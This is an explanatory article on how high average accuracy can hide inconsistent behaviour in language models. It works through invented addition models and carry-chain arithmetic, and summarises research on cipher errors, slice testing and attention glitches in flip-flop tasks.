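# Why high average accuracy can hide inconsistent behaviour on reasoning and algorithmic tasks

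## What an accuracy score averages over

Average accuracy is the share of test items that a system answers correctly. It is the usual measure of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer runs the model on questions with known answers and publishes a single percentage. That percentage estimates the model's chance of correctly answering a random question of the same kind. It does not show which questions the model gets wrong, or whether the model would get them wrong again.

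The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes models that plainly do badly at a task from models whose performance looks adequate but turns out to be unstable. Instability is harder to detect than poor performance, which any test exposes. A model that scores 99% can still fail every time on one narrow kind of question, or fail at random on any question.

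### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are chunks such as a short word, part of a word or a few digits. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks built around an operation called attention. At each position in the text, attention gives a weight to each earlier position and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. For example, to write the next digit of a sum, the network must put most of its weight on the digits in the correct column, and it can produce a wrong digit if it puts the weight on another column.

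Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random decoding, or sampling, picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Greedy decoding should remove this variation, but a little remains. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated greedy runs of identical questions and found that correctness differed in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, because the software running the models is not fully deterministic.

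Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

In exact-match scoring, a program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with the reference and awards 1 or 0. This program can make mistakes, so when a model scores 99%, some of the missing 1% may be grading errors. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) documents a mismatch in its own scoring program that lowered measured accuracy on a science test when models wrote a chain of thought first.

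### The formula

Let $x$ be an input from the test distribution $D$, $y(x)$ its correct answer, $p$ a way of wording the prompt (the text that the model receives), and $\varepsilon$ the random numbers behind the sampling. The average accuracy of a model $M$ is then

$$\text{Acc}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\mathbf{1}\{M(p(x),\varepsilon)=y(x)\}\big].$$

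The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the three expectations average it over inputs, wordings and chance. Evaluators rarely compute all three averages. They test $N$ items with one wording, often running each item only once, and report the fraction correct.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. People usually want to know generalised accuracy, but its error bars are wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. A score can also depend heavily on the single wording used for the prompt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, moving the instruction away from the sentence the model had to classify cut accuracy by 6 to 47 percentage points, but the same change did not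 affect accuracy on two reasoning tests.

Let $s(x)$ be the chance of a right answer to input $x$, averaged over wordings and random numbers. Average accuracy is the mean of $s(x)$ over the test distribution, so very different functions $s$ can have the same average accuracy.

### Why algorithmic tasks suit the question

An algorithmic task has one checkable answer per input, determined by a procedure that works for inputs of any size. Examples are addition, sorting and parity (deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones). These tasks are useful for testing language models, though people seldom need a model for them, since a calculator or a few lines of code will do.

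One advantage of addition is that a program can compute the correct answer and check the model's answer against it exactly. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote hundreds of elementary questions for current models and audited 251 families of closely related prompts. They removed 115 of these families for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task. When a model errs on only 1% of items, flaws this common would account for most of its apparent errors.

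A program can also generate unlimited instances, so a researcher who suspects that a model has trouble with one kind of input can make ten thousand examples of it. The researcher can vary the size of the same task, for example from 5 digits to 500, to find where the model stops working.

### Three models that score 99%

In this invented example, three models take a test of addition problems. One problem in a hundred has a long chain of carries, as in 999,999 + 1, where every column produces a carry. One problem in a hundred has numbers of more than 20 digits.

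Three models each score 99% on addition but make different errors. The erratic model gets any sum wrong with probability 1%, independently on each call. The carry-blind model makes mistakes only on sums with a long chain of carries, where it always drops the carry partway along. The length-limited model gets every sum right up to 20 digits and every longer sum wrong.

A user of the erratic model cannot fully trust any single sum. Over a hundred calls, the chance of at least one wrong answer is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Asking twice is a good remedy, though, because two independent calls are both wrong only once in 10,000.

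Most users of the carry-blind model never see an error, but a bookkeeper whose totals often pass round numbers sees them constantly. Asking again gives the same wrong answer, so agreement between two runs is no evidence that the answer is correct, although it was decent evidence with the erratic model.

The length-limited model is the easiest to use if the user knows the limit, because it is as accurate as a calculator on numbers below that length. A user who does not know the limit and works with 40-digit numbers gets only wrong answers, with no warning.

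Changing the mix of inputs also affects the models' scores differently. If a share $q$ of the problems has long carries and a share $r$ has more than 20 digits, the carry-blind model scores $1-q$ and the length-limited model scores $1-r$. The erratic model still scores 99% whatever the mix.

| Mix of inputs | Erratic | Carry-blind | Length-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test: 1% long carries, 1% over 20 digits | 99% | 99% | 99% |
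| Short sums without long carries | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Bookkeeping: 30% long carries, none over 20 digits | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| Large-number work: 1% long carries, 80% over 20 digits | 99% | 99% | 20% |

This gives the erratic model an odd sort of advantage: its test result is the only one that holds for every user.

A formula in Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows what the score leaves out. The variance of a score splits into a part between questions and a part within them:

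$$\text{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big],$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a score of that type the total is always $a(1-a)$, with $a$ the average accuracy. At 99% that comes to 0.0099 for all three models. In the erratic model the whole amount lies within questions, and in the other two it lies entirely between them. So the mean fixes the total and leaves the split completely open.

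Real scores also show this pattern, though less clearly. A set of language models that NIST examined averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one about whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent on each individual question in the table task than in the logic task, but their success varied more from one question to the next.

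The three invented models are easy to tell apart. Running a 1,000-item test twice gives about ten errors per run. The erratic model's two lists of errors will rarely share an item, while each of the other models will make the same errors both times. Scoring slices, which are subsets of the test whose items share some property, then separates those two models. The carry-blind model scores 0% on the slice with long carries, and the length-limited model scores 0% on the slice above 20 digits. But someone has to think of the carry slice first. Size is a more obvious property to vary, and *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies a related idea by reporting a stability score and a "collapse point" alongside accuracy, to show how performance declines as conditions get harder.

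### Average and worst-case correctness

Computer scientists have long faced a similar choice when they compare algorithms. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) describes worst-case analysis, which summarises an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of size $n$, written $\min_{|z|=n} \text{Perf}(A,z)$. For an algorithm that uses random numbers, Perf can be the probability of a correct answer. By this measure, the erratic model scores 0.99 at every size. The carry-blind model scores 0 at any size large enough for a long carry chain, and the length-limited model scores 1 up to 20 digits and 0 after that.

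Worst-case correctness is stricter than average accuracy because it requires a model to answer every input in a stated set correctly. Whether a model meets this standard therefore depends on the set. The length-limited model is worst-case correct on sums of up to 20 digits, so its zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model answers every instance correctly, is 20. The carry-blind model is worst-case correct on sums without long carries. The erratic model is not worst-case correct on any set of sums, because it will eventually get any sum wrong if asked repeatedly.

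Roughgarden's main objection to worst-case analysis is that it is too pessimistic. The simplex method, a standard technique for optimisation under linear constraints, handles problems with millions of variables, yet in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which it takes exponential time. Its worst case is therefore worse than that of the ellipsoid method, even though the ellipsoid method is slower in practice. Roughgarden also argues that, outside security, it is rather paranoid to assume that someone picks each input to defeat the algorithm.

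Averages mislead in the opposite direction when the assumed mix of inputs is wrong. Roughgarden's *Distributional Analysis* (2020) describes the case of QuickSort, a sorting algorithm. One simple version is fast on lists in random order and slow on lists that are already sorted. A random shuffle almost never produces a sorted list, so the average speed over shuffled lists looks excellent. But a program that keeps re-sorting a list already in order is slow every time. This example concerns speed rather than correctness, but the carry-blind model has the same problem, because an average is only as reliable as the match between the test mix and the user's mix.

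### Structured and sporadic failure

Failures are structured when errors concentrate on inputs that share a describable property, such as a long chain of carries or a length above 20 digits. They are sporadic when errors are scattered over inputs or runs and no property predicts them. An engineer can route long sums to a calculator, but no such rule works for sporadic errors, so the engineer has to run the model several times on each input or check its answers.

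*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction. It splits a model's error over many runs of the same question into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. With squared error on a right-or-wrong score, the erratic model has an error-incoherence of 0.99 and the other two have 0.

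The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. A model might fail on the same fifty questions every time, even if those questions have nothing in common. Its errors would then be entirely bias, but they would also be sporadic, because nobody could have predicted them from a property of the questions.

High average accuracy can hide inconsistency in the newest models too. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the top five models answered 96 to 98% of elementary questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when success required getting all 16 tries right (four runs on each of four related prompts, a version of pass^k). Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model missed on every run, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on its close variants, so even the repeatable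 errors were not clearly tied to particular kinds of question. Most of the wrong answers involved misreading images. On the mathematical and algorithmic prompts alone, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.3% by the same strict measure.

### A thousand errors a day

A service with 99.9% accuracy that handles a million calls a day makes about 1,000 errors a day. The mean accuracy determines this expected number, but not how the errors are distributed across calls.

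If the errors are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 32, and a support team can plan for it. But the errors could instead all come from one kind of sum, which a single client submits in a batch of 30,000 at the end of each month. The service would then make no mistakes for 29 days and 30,000 on the thirtieth, and its accuracy over the month would still be 99.9%.

Errors also differ in severity. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy gives the same weight to a formatting slip and a deleted file. To account for severity, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, measure risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity. If 999 of the day's errors cost a dollar each and the last one costs $100,000, that error accounts for 99% of the loss.

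### What the mean is good for

Mean accuracy is stable over a large test set. For accuracy $a$ on $N$ items, its standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/N}$, which is about a tenth of a percentage point for 99% accuracy on 10,000 items. One call per item is enough to estimate the mean, but estimating the success rate on each item takes many more. Kelly and colleagues used six runs per prompt, and Hägele and colleagues generally used at least 30.

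For some purposes, average accuracy is the right measure. When all errors do equal harm, the expected loss is the number of calls times the error rate times the harm per error, so the error rate is the only property of the model that matters. If errors are also independent, the actual loss stays close to the expected loss. If they are recoverable, later successes can make up for the damage from any single error. A model that suggests tags for photographs, where the user can fix a bad tag with one click, comes close to meeting all three conditions.

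Mean accuracy ranks models by consistency fairly well. Faghih and colleagues compared accuracy with the share of questions that a model answered correctly under every wording they tried. The two rankings were similar, with a Kendall correlation (1 means identical order) of 0.83 to 0.93 depending on the benchmark. They agreed less for models with similar accuracy. Of 164 pairs of models within three points of each other on accuracy, 40 had a more accurate model that was less consistent.

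## Errors confined to rare input patterns

A model can use the wrong rule and still score close to 100% if that rule gives the right answer on nearly every test item. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives a small example. Each input is a sequence of three symbols. If all three differ, the correct answer is the last one, so x, y, z gives z. If the third symbol repeats the first, the correct answer is the middle one, so a, b, a gives b. A model that always copies the last symbol gets the first kind of input right and the second kind wrong. If the second kind made up one input in a thousand, the model would score 99.9%.

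On the rare inputs, this model does worse than guessing, because the copying rule is never right there, while a random guess among $V$ symbols is right with probability $1/V$. So when a model scores below chance on some group of inputs, it has probably learned a wrong rule for them rather than learned nothing.

### Carry chains in six-digit addition

In addition, the size of the gap follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that all digits are uniformly random. Of the 100 possible digit pairs in a column, 45 sum to 10 or more, so a column generates a carry with probability 0.45. Ten pairs sum to exactly 9. A column like that generates no carry, but it passes one on if it receives one, and this happens with probability 0.1. The chance that a carry starts in the units column and runs through the other five columns, as in 777,777 + 222,223, is therefore

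$$0.45 \times 0.1^5 = 0.0000045,$$

or 4.5 in a million. A model that fails all of these sums scores 99.99955%. A test of 10,000 random sums has about a 4% chance of including even one of them, and a tester who wanted a 95% chance would need about 666,000 sums.

Partial rules can be worse than this and still look good. The table covers models that handle a carry only over a limited distance.

| The model fails when a carry passes through | Share of random six-digit sums | Expected number in 10,000 tests | Accuracy |
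|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more columns | 21.3% | 2,129 | 78.7% |
| 2 or more columns | 1.8% | 180 | 98.2% |
| 3 or more columns | 0.135% | 13.5 | 99.865% |
| 4 or more columns | 0.009% | 0.9 | 99.991% |
| all 5 columns | 0.00045% | 0.045 | 99.99955% |

Each extra column that a model learns to handle removes more than nine-tenths of its remaining errors, so each further column lowers the error rate by less. Training adjusts a network to lower its average loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Sums with a full carry chain barely affect that average, because only about eight in 1.8 million random six-digit sums have one.

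### Inside small addition transformers

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found a gap of this kind in a real network. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 1.8 million five-digit sums. It had three attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel. The model wrote its answers from left to right, which makes carries difficult because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts in the rightmost column.

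To find the failure, Quirke and Barez listed the sub-tasks that any correct method of addition must perform. It must add the two digits in a column, use a carry from the column to the right, and pass a carry through a column that sums to 9. They then sorted the training sums by the hardest sub-task involved and plotted the loss for each group and each answer digit. The loss stayed erratic on sums that required passing a carry through a 9. The model could do 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column, but not 445 + 555, where it passes through two.

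The attention patterns showed that, for a typical digit of the answer, one head read the digits in the same column and the other two read the columns one and two places to the right. Quirke and Barez checked these roles by ablation, replacing a head's output with its average value. Ablating the head that read the digit's own column raised the loss on carry-free sums from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The method they reconstructed uses digits from at most two columns to the right. Applied by hand to 445 + 555, it gives 0000 instead of 1000, because the thousands digit needs a carry that starts three columns away.

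A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports that a one-layer model got 12,621 sums per million wrong, close to the rate the reconstructed method predicts. In five-digit addition, a carry can start in any of three columns and still pass through two more, so on uniformly random digits the method should fail on $3 \times 0.45 \times 0.1^2$ of all sums, or 13,500 per million. The method doesn't explain one of the paper's examples, in which the model answers 555 + 446 with 0901. A method that looks only one column back would give that answer, but it would fail on about 17% of sums, so the reconstructed method's prediction is much closer to the measured rate.

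The rarity of long carries in the training data does not seem to explain the errors, since the 2023 study had already added extra ones. In the follow-up, adding more made a one-layer model learn faster but did not lower its final loss. Adding heads to the single layer didn't help either, nor did using two layers with two heads each. The smallest network that worked had two layers with three heads each. Quirke and colleagues modified 60% of their training examples to include more hard cases, for instance by changing digits so that more columns summed to 9. Two-layer models for 5 to 13 digits then made between zero and three errors per million sums, while the 14-digit model made 199.

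The accurate models give each column one of three labels: "carry" if its digits sum to 10 or more, "no carry" if they sum to 8 or less, and "uncertain" if they sum to 9. To determine whether a carry reaches a given column, the model in effect checks the columns to its right, one by one, until it reaches one that isn't uncertain. In 555 + 448, the units column is a carry and the tens and hundreds columns are uncertain, so the carry passes through both and the answer starts with 1. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) also found that the first layer of a small addition model separates sums below 10 from sums of 10 or more, with 9 as a special case.

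Quirke and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's internal values. When they replaced the value for a single carry with the one from another sum, only the answer digit that depended on that carry changed. In a five-digit model, they also kept only the 48 of 152 components that their account required and replaced the rest with averages. The model kept 94% of its accuracy, but it kept none when they chose the 48 components at random.

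This kind of evidence matters because even a million random sums can miss a rare case. In ten-digit addition, a carry runs from the units through all the other columns about once in 2.2 billion random sums, so a test of a million would almost certainly not include one. Knowing the network's method gives some reason to expect the right answer in that case. However, the evidence covers networks of about 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models add in the same way.

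Arithmetic has other rare patterns besides long carries. The team's first subtraction models answered −000000 instead of +000000 when the two numbers were equal. Two random six-digit numbers are equal once in a million times, so a model with no other fault would score 99.9999%. Carries also matter for sums longer than those in training. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), nearly all failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in a row.

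### Errors that follow the training data

Developers control the mix of examples in a large language model's training data less closely than researchers did in these addition experiments. Most of the text comes from the internet, where some tasks and sentences are far more common than others. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that these differences would affect accuracy even on tasks where frequency should be irrelevant.

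One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message and every shift. Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, correctly decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common online (Julius Caesar used 3), while a shift of 2 is rare. GPT-4 also scored 76% at joining the first letters of a list of words, but 3% at joining the second letters.

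GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the content of the answer. With a shift of 13, the most common one online, it decoded 51% of messages when they were ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% when they were jumbles, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When the task was to reverse a list of words, the corresponding scores were 97% and 53%.

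McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, explain this with Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

Only one message fits a cipher's input, so every other message should have zero probability, however common it is as text. But a network estimates this fit imperfectly, so several messages remain possible and the model tends towards the one that is more common as text. In one test sentence, names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". When the cipher used an unfamiliar shift, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous quotations, including a line from *Hamlet*.

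These errors follow a pattern, but the property that predicts them, how likely a sentence is, is not part of the task. Someone who knows how ciphers work has no reason to test likely and unlikely sentences separately, and a test built from ordinary English would contain almost no unlikely ones. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some inputs are harder for language models than others. They used plain prompts and said that better prompting could raise the scores.

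Reasoning models reduced the problem. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. The model scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on the rarer second-letter ones, though it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. The gap returned on harder inputs. When all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1-preview was clearly better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse.

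Later evidence also suggests that models make more errors on unusual inputs, though some of it is limited. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes an example in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly but repeatedly expressed doubt about the result because it was not sensible English. When asked to encode a text, it got the steps right but the final answer wrong. In *CipherBank* (2025), models generally decrypted familiar material, such as Shakespeare quotations, better than the sort of personal data people actually encrypt. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5 used more tokens and was less accurate on short programs in an unexpected notation than on programs in the standard notation, and a higher token limit did not close the accuracy gap.

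The largest gap comes from *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), which posed 80 programming problems in common and in very rare programming languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in the rare languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. Even this average is misleading, because the model solved 9 of the 20 easy problems and none of the other 60. Without feedback on its programs, allowing GPT-5.4 eight attempts instead of one raised the share of Befunge-98 problems it solved at least once from 5% to only 8.8% (pass@8).

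Rarity does not explain the whole gap, because the designers of these languages also made them difficult on purpose. A program in Befunge-98, for example, runs in several directions across a grid. Sharma and Chopra also tested models from 2025 and early 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. The ciphers isolate the effect of rarity better, because shifting letters by two is no harder than shifting them by three.

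### Accuracy by slice

The obvious remedy is to score each slice separately. If the slices do not overlap, and slice $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the test and has accuracy $a_g$, then

$$\text{Acc} = \sum_g p_g\,a_g, \qquad \text{worst-slice accuracy} = \min_g a_g.$$

The average does put some limit on how bad a slice can be. A slice cannot contain more errors than the whole test, so

$$1-a_g \le \frac{1-\text{Acc}}{p_g}.$$

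A model with 99% average accuracy on a test must have at least 90% accuracy on any input pattern that makes up a tenth of the test, but it could have 0% accuracy on a pattern that makes up a hundredth.

The measure comes from research on classifiers, where it is called worst-group accuracy. A standard example is a program that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs appear over water, so the program can do well on average by relying on the background and still do badly on waterbirds photographed over land. Researchers therefore report accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the program does worst, and some training methods optimize it directly.

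For addition, testing a slice made up only of long carries takes far fewer examples than testing random sums. A tester can create a full carry chain in a six-digit sum by choosing units digits that sum to at least 10 and five other pairs that sum to 9. A model that always fails on long carries will fail on the first such sum, whereas finding the same fault with random sums would probably take hundreds of thousands of them.

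Accuracy estimates from small slices are noisy, and focusing on the lowest score makes this worse. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 95% on each of 50 slices, and the tester uses 20 items per slice. There is a 55% chance that at least one slice will score 80% or lower by luck. A tester who finds a low-scoring slice should test the model on new items from it before drawing any conclusions.

The bigger limitation is that researchers must think of the slices in advance. Quirke and Barez could do this because people have understood carrying for centuries, but their group of sums with a 9 column was still too broad, since it mixed short carries that the model could handle with long ones that it could not. McCoy and colleagues found their slices by asking which inputs would be hard for a system trained to predict internet text. Where nobody has a theory of the task or of how training shapes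 the model's errors, a model could score perfectly on every listed slice and still fail completely on an unlisted one.

### Checking for the algorithm itself

Another approach is to check whether the model uses the right procedure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) write down rules that must hold for any correct procedure, then test whether the network's internal values satisfy them. They call this symbolic-mechanistic evaluation.

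One example is turning English requests into database queries. A request might ask for a "url" when the database column is called "website", so a correct procedure has to consult the schema, which describes the database's tables and columns. Habibi and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one with schemas and one without. On new requests, the model trained without schemas still got 93.5% of table and column names right, compared with 99.1% for the model trained with them, because it had learned which names usually go with which words.

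They then made 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. A pair passed if changing the word shifted the model's preference between answers, restoring the internal values at one layer undid at least 90% of that shift, and that layer also worked for most other pairs. For the model trained with schemas, 76% of pairs passed, compared with 59% for the other model.

This supports the method less strongly than Habibi and colleagues suggest. A model that never saw a schema in training passed more than half the time, so a pass alone means little. When ordinary scoring required the whole query to be right, the model trained with schemas scored 94.0% and the other 72.1%, a wider gap than the new test produced. The clearest evidence came from removing the schema from the prompt, which didn't require looking inside the network. The model trained with schemas then fell from 94.0% to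 0%, which shows that it depended on them.

Evidence from inside a model can also miss rare errors when it relies on averages. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives statistical guarantees about how many attention heads are enough for a task, and finds that models with the same accuracy can need different numbers of heads. The paper counts a set of heads as enough if its success rate is above 90% on randomly drawn prompts, so a set could meet that standard and still fail every time on a rare pattern.

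In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, the parts of a network that researchers have identified as responsible for a task. The task was to complete a sentence that mentions two people, one of them twice, with the name of the other person. They replaced the rest of the network with average values and found that the circuits for GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, matched 97.3 to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors. In a separate set of 26,000 prompts, the model made 225 errors, and the best-known circuit reproduced 14.2% of them. Adding some of the attention heads that the circuit left out raised this to 75.1% and barely changed its agreement on correct answers. The original circuit explained well how GPT-2 gets the name right, but it left out most of the causes of the model's mistakes.

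## Sporadic errors in a one-bit memory task

Scoring by slice finds errors only if they share a property that someone has thought of. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied a task that has few such properties because the model only has to remember one bit. Transformers appeared to learn the task perfectly but still made scattered errors. Liu and colleagues named these errors attention glitches, meaning occasional wrong lookups by the transformer's attention.

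### Write, read and ignore

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. In flip-flop language modelling, the model receives a string of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. Write (w) stores the bit that comes after it. Ignore (i) leaves the stored bit alone, and the bit after it is a distraction. After read (r), the model has to produce the stored bit, which is always the one that followed the latest w. Here is a short example:

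| String | w 1 | i 0 | r 1 | w 0 | i 1 | i 1 | r ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is 0. A model that repeated the latest bit would answer 1, and so would a model that took a majority vote over all the earlier bits.

Liu and colleagues generated strings of $T$ symbols from a distribution called $\text{FFL}(T, \mathbf{p})$. The first instruction is always a write and the last is always a read. The others are drawn independently, with probabilities $\mathbf{p} = (p_w, p_r, p_i)$ for write, read and ignore. The bits after writes and ignores are uniformly random. Only the bits after reads have a right answer, so only they count towards the score.

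Many larger algorithms contain this task. In addition, for example, the carry is a stored bit. A column whose digits sum to 9 leaves it unchanged, like an ignore instruction, and every other column writes a new value. Checking a plan can also involve a flip-flop. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) points out that in STRIPS, a standard planning notation, deciding whether a condition holds can require finding the last action that changed it.

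The point applies more generally, because Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that flip-flops arranged in layers, each feeding the next, can reproduce any finite-memory machine that contains no reversible cycle. Parity is the simplest exception, because every 1 in the input flips the stored bit and a second 1 flips it back.

### Perfect on held-out strings, unreliable on others

The main model was a transformer with 6 layers and 19 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it on 160,000 strings of 512 symbols, in which 80% of instructions were ignores and the rest were split evenly between writes and reads. They then used three test sets:

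| Test set | Share of ignores | Strings | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | 80% | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 100,000 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 3,000 | 345,781 |

In sparse strings, the model often has to retrieve the latest write from far back. In dense strings, that write is usually close, but the model has to distinguish it from many older ones.

Except for a few that had not finished learning, the networks made no errors on new strings from the training distribution. On sparse and dense strings, they had what Liu and colleagues call a long, irregular tail of errors. Error rates varied widely across 500 training runs of the main model with different random seeds. Both the starting weights and the order of the training data affected these rates. Error rates also jumped up and down between checkpoints of a single training run, even while accuracy on the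 training distribution stayed flat.

The training distribution contains too few hard cases for an ordinary test to reveal this. Only about one read in 60,000 is separated from its write by at least 100 instructions, so the test of 26,508 reads probably contained no such reads. In the sparse strings, about one read in four has a gap that long.

These failures are partly structured, since they are more common in sparse and dense strings. Within those strings they look sporadic, because wrong answers occurred at many different distances from the write, and a new seed could produce a network with far more or far fewer of them.

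Liu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size set of numbers, its state, from each symbol to the next. It can overwrite part of the state at a write, leave it unchanged at an ignore, and use it at a read. It does not search the earlier text, so old writes do not interfere with the latest one. The LSTM had a single layer and 133,000 parameters and trained on a twentieth as many strings. It made no errors on either the sparse or the dense set in any of 100 runs.

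Even that result does not prove that a network is correct on every input. A network that gets all 353,875 sparse reads right could still have a true error rate as high as about 8 in a million on such reads (at 95% confidence). Liu and colleagues also note that recurrent networks might fail over extremely long distances.

### How attention can fail

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can do the task. The first layer marks the bits that follow a w, and the second attends to the latest marked bit. But they chose the weights by hand for a given string length, whereas a real network has to learn them through training.

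They rejected the simple explanation that the networks only use the last few symbols. The networks were mostly right on sparse strings, where a network that did this would be close to guessing, and they made errors on dense strings, where it would have no trouble.

A better explanation is dilution. Attention gives each earlier position $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

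$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

No attention weight is exactly zero, so every additional position takes a little weight away from the right one. Suppose an attention head has learned to disregard everything except writes, and gives the latest write a score of 3 and each older write a score of 0. Since $e^3$ is about 20, the latest write counts as much as 20 older ones. It gets 45% of the weight near the end of a typical training string, where there are about 25 older writes, but 15% near the end of a dense string, where there are about 114.

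The head in effect takes a weighted vote on the bit, and it makes an error when the older writes outvote the latest one. With 25 older writes, an error requires at least 23 of them to hold the opposite bit, which happens about once in 100,000 reads. With 114, it requires at least 68, which happens about once in 40 reads. The errors would look random to a tester because they depend on a chance surplus of zeros or ones among bits that don't affect the correct answer.

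Liu and colleagues proved a general limit. If all scores lie between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, no position in a string of length $T$ can get a weight above

$$\frac{e^{2\sigma}}{e^{2\sigma} + T - 1},$$

which shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) also proves that softmax attention spreads out on larger inputs. Spreading does not always cause errors, since a network can learn to make the contribution of ignored symbols zero, as the head in the example does.

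Sharper attention can fail differently, by concentrating on the wrong position. Suppose a head attends only to the position with the highest score. For a read at position $i$, the score of position $j$ is 4 if it holds a write and 0 otherwise, plus a small position-dependent term, $0.0001 \times i \times j$. The only write is at position 1.

For a read at position 100, the write scores 4.01 and the ignored symbol just before the read scores 0.99, so the head picks the write. For a read at position 300, the write scores 4.03 but the symbol just before the read scores 8.97, so the head picks that irrelevant symbol instead.

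Reversing the sign of the small term doesn't help. If there are writes at positions 1 and 299, the earlier one then scores 3.97 and the later one −4.97, so the head returns an outdated bit. Liu and colleagues proved that, in a one-layer model with this kind of position encoding, the term's coefficient must be exactly zero for the head to work at every length. Training on strings of limited length puts little pressure on the coefficient to reach exactly zero, because any sufficiently small value works on those strings.

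A one-layer network trained on strings of length 500 showed something similar. On a string of 834 symbols with two writes, attention focused on the latest write at early positions, then drifted away from it. By the end of the string, attention was entirely on recent symbols that held no information about the stored bit.

### What 10,625 models showed about remedies

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to eliminate these errors, with at least 25 runs of each regularisation or architecture setting. The techniques they tried included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and attention sharpening, which adds a penalty when an attention head spreads its weight over many positions.

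| Change | Effect on errors | Removed them? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a mix that includes sparse and dense strings | By far the largest reduction | In 6 of 25 runs |
| More data or more training steps | Fewer on sparse strings, more on dense ones | No |
| Different network size | No consistent effect | No |
| 50% dropout on the embeddings (the input vectors) | About a hundredfold reduction on sparse strings | No |
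| Attention sharpening | About a tenfold reduction | No |
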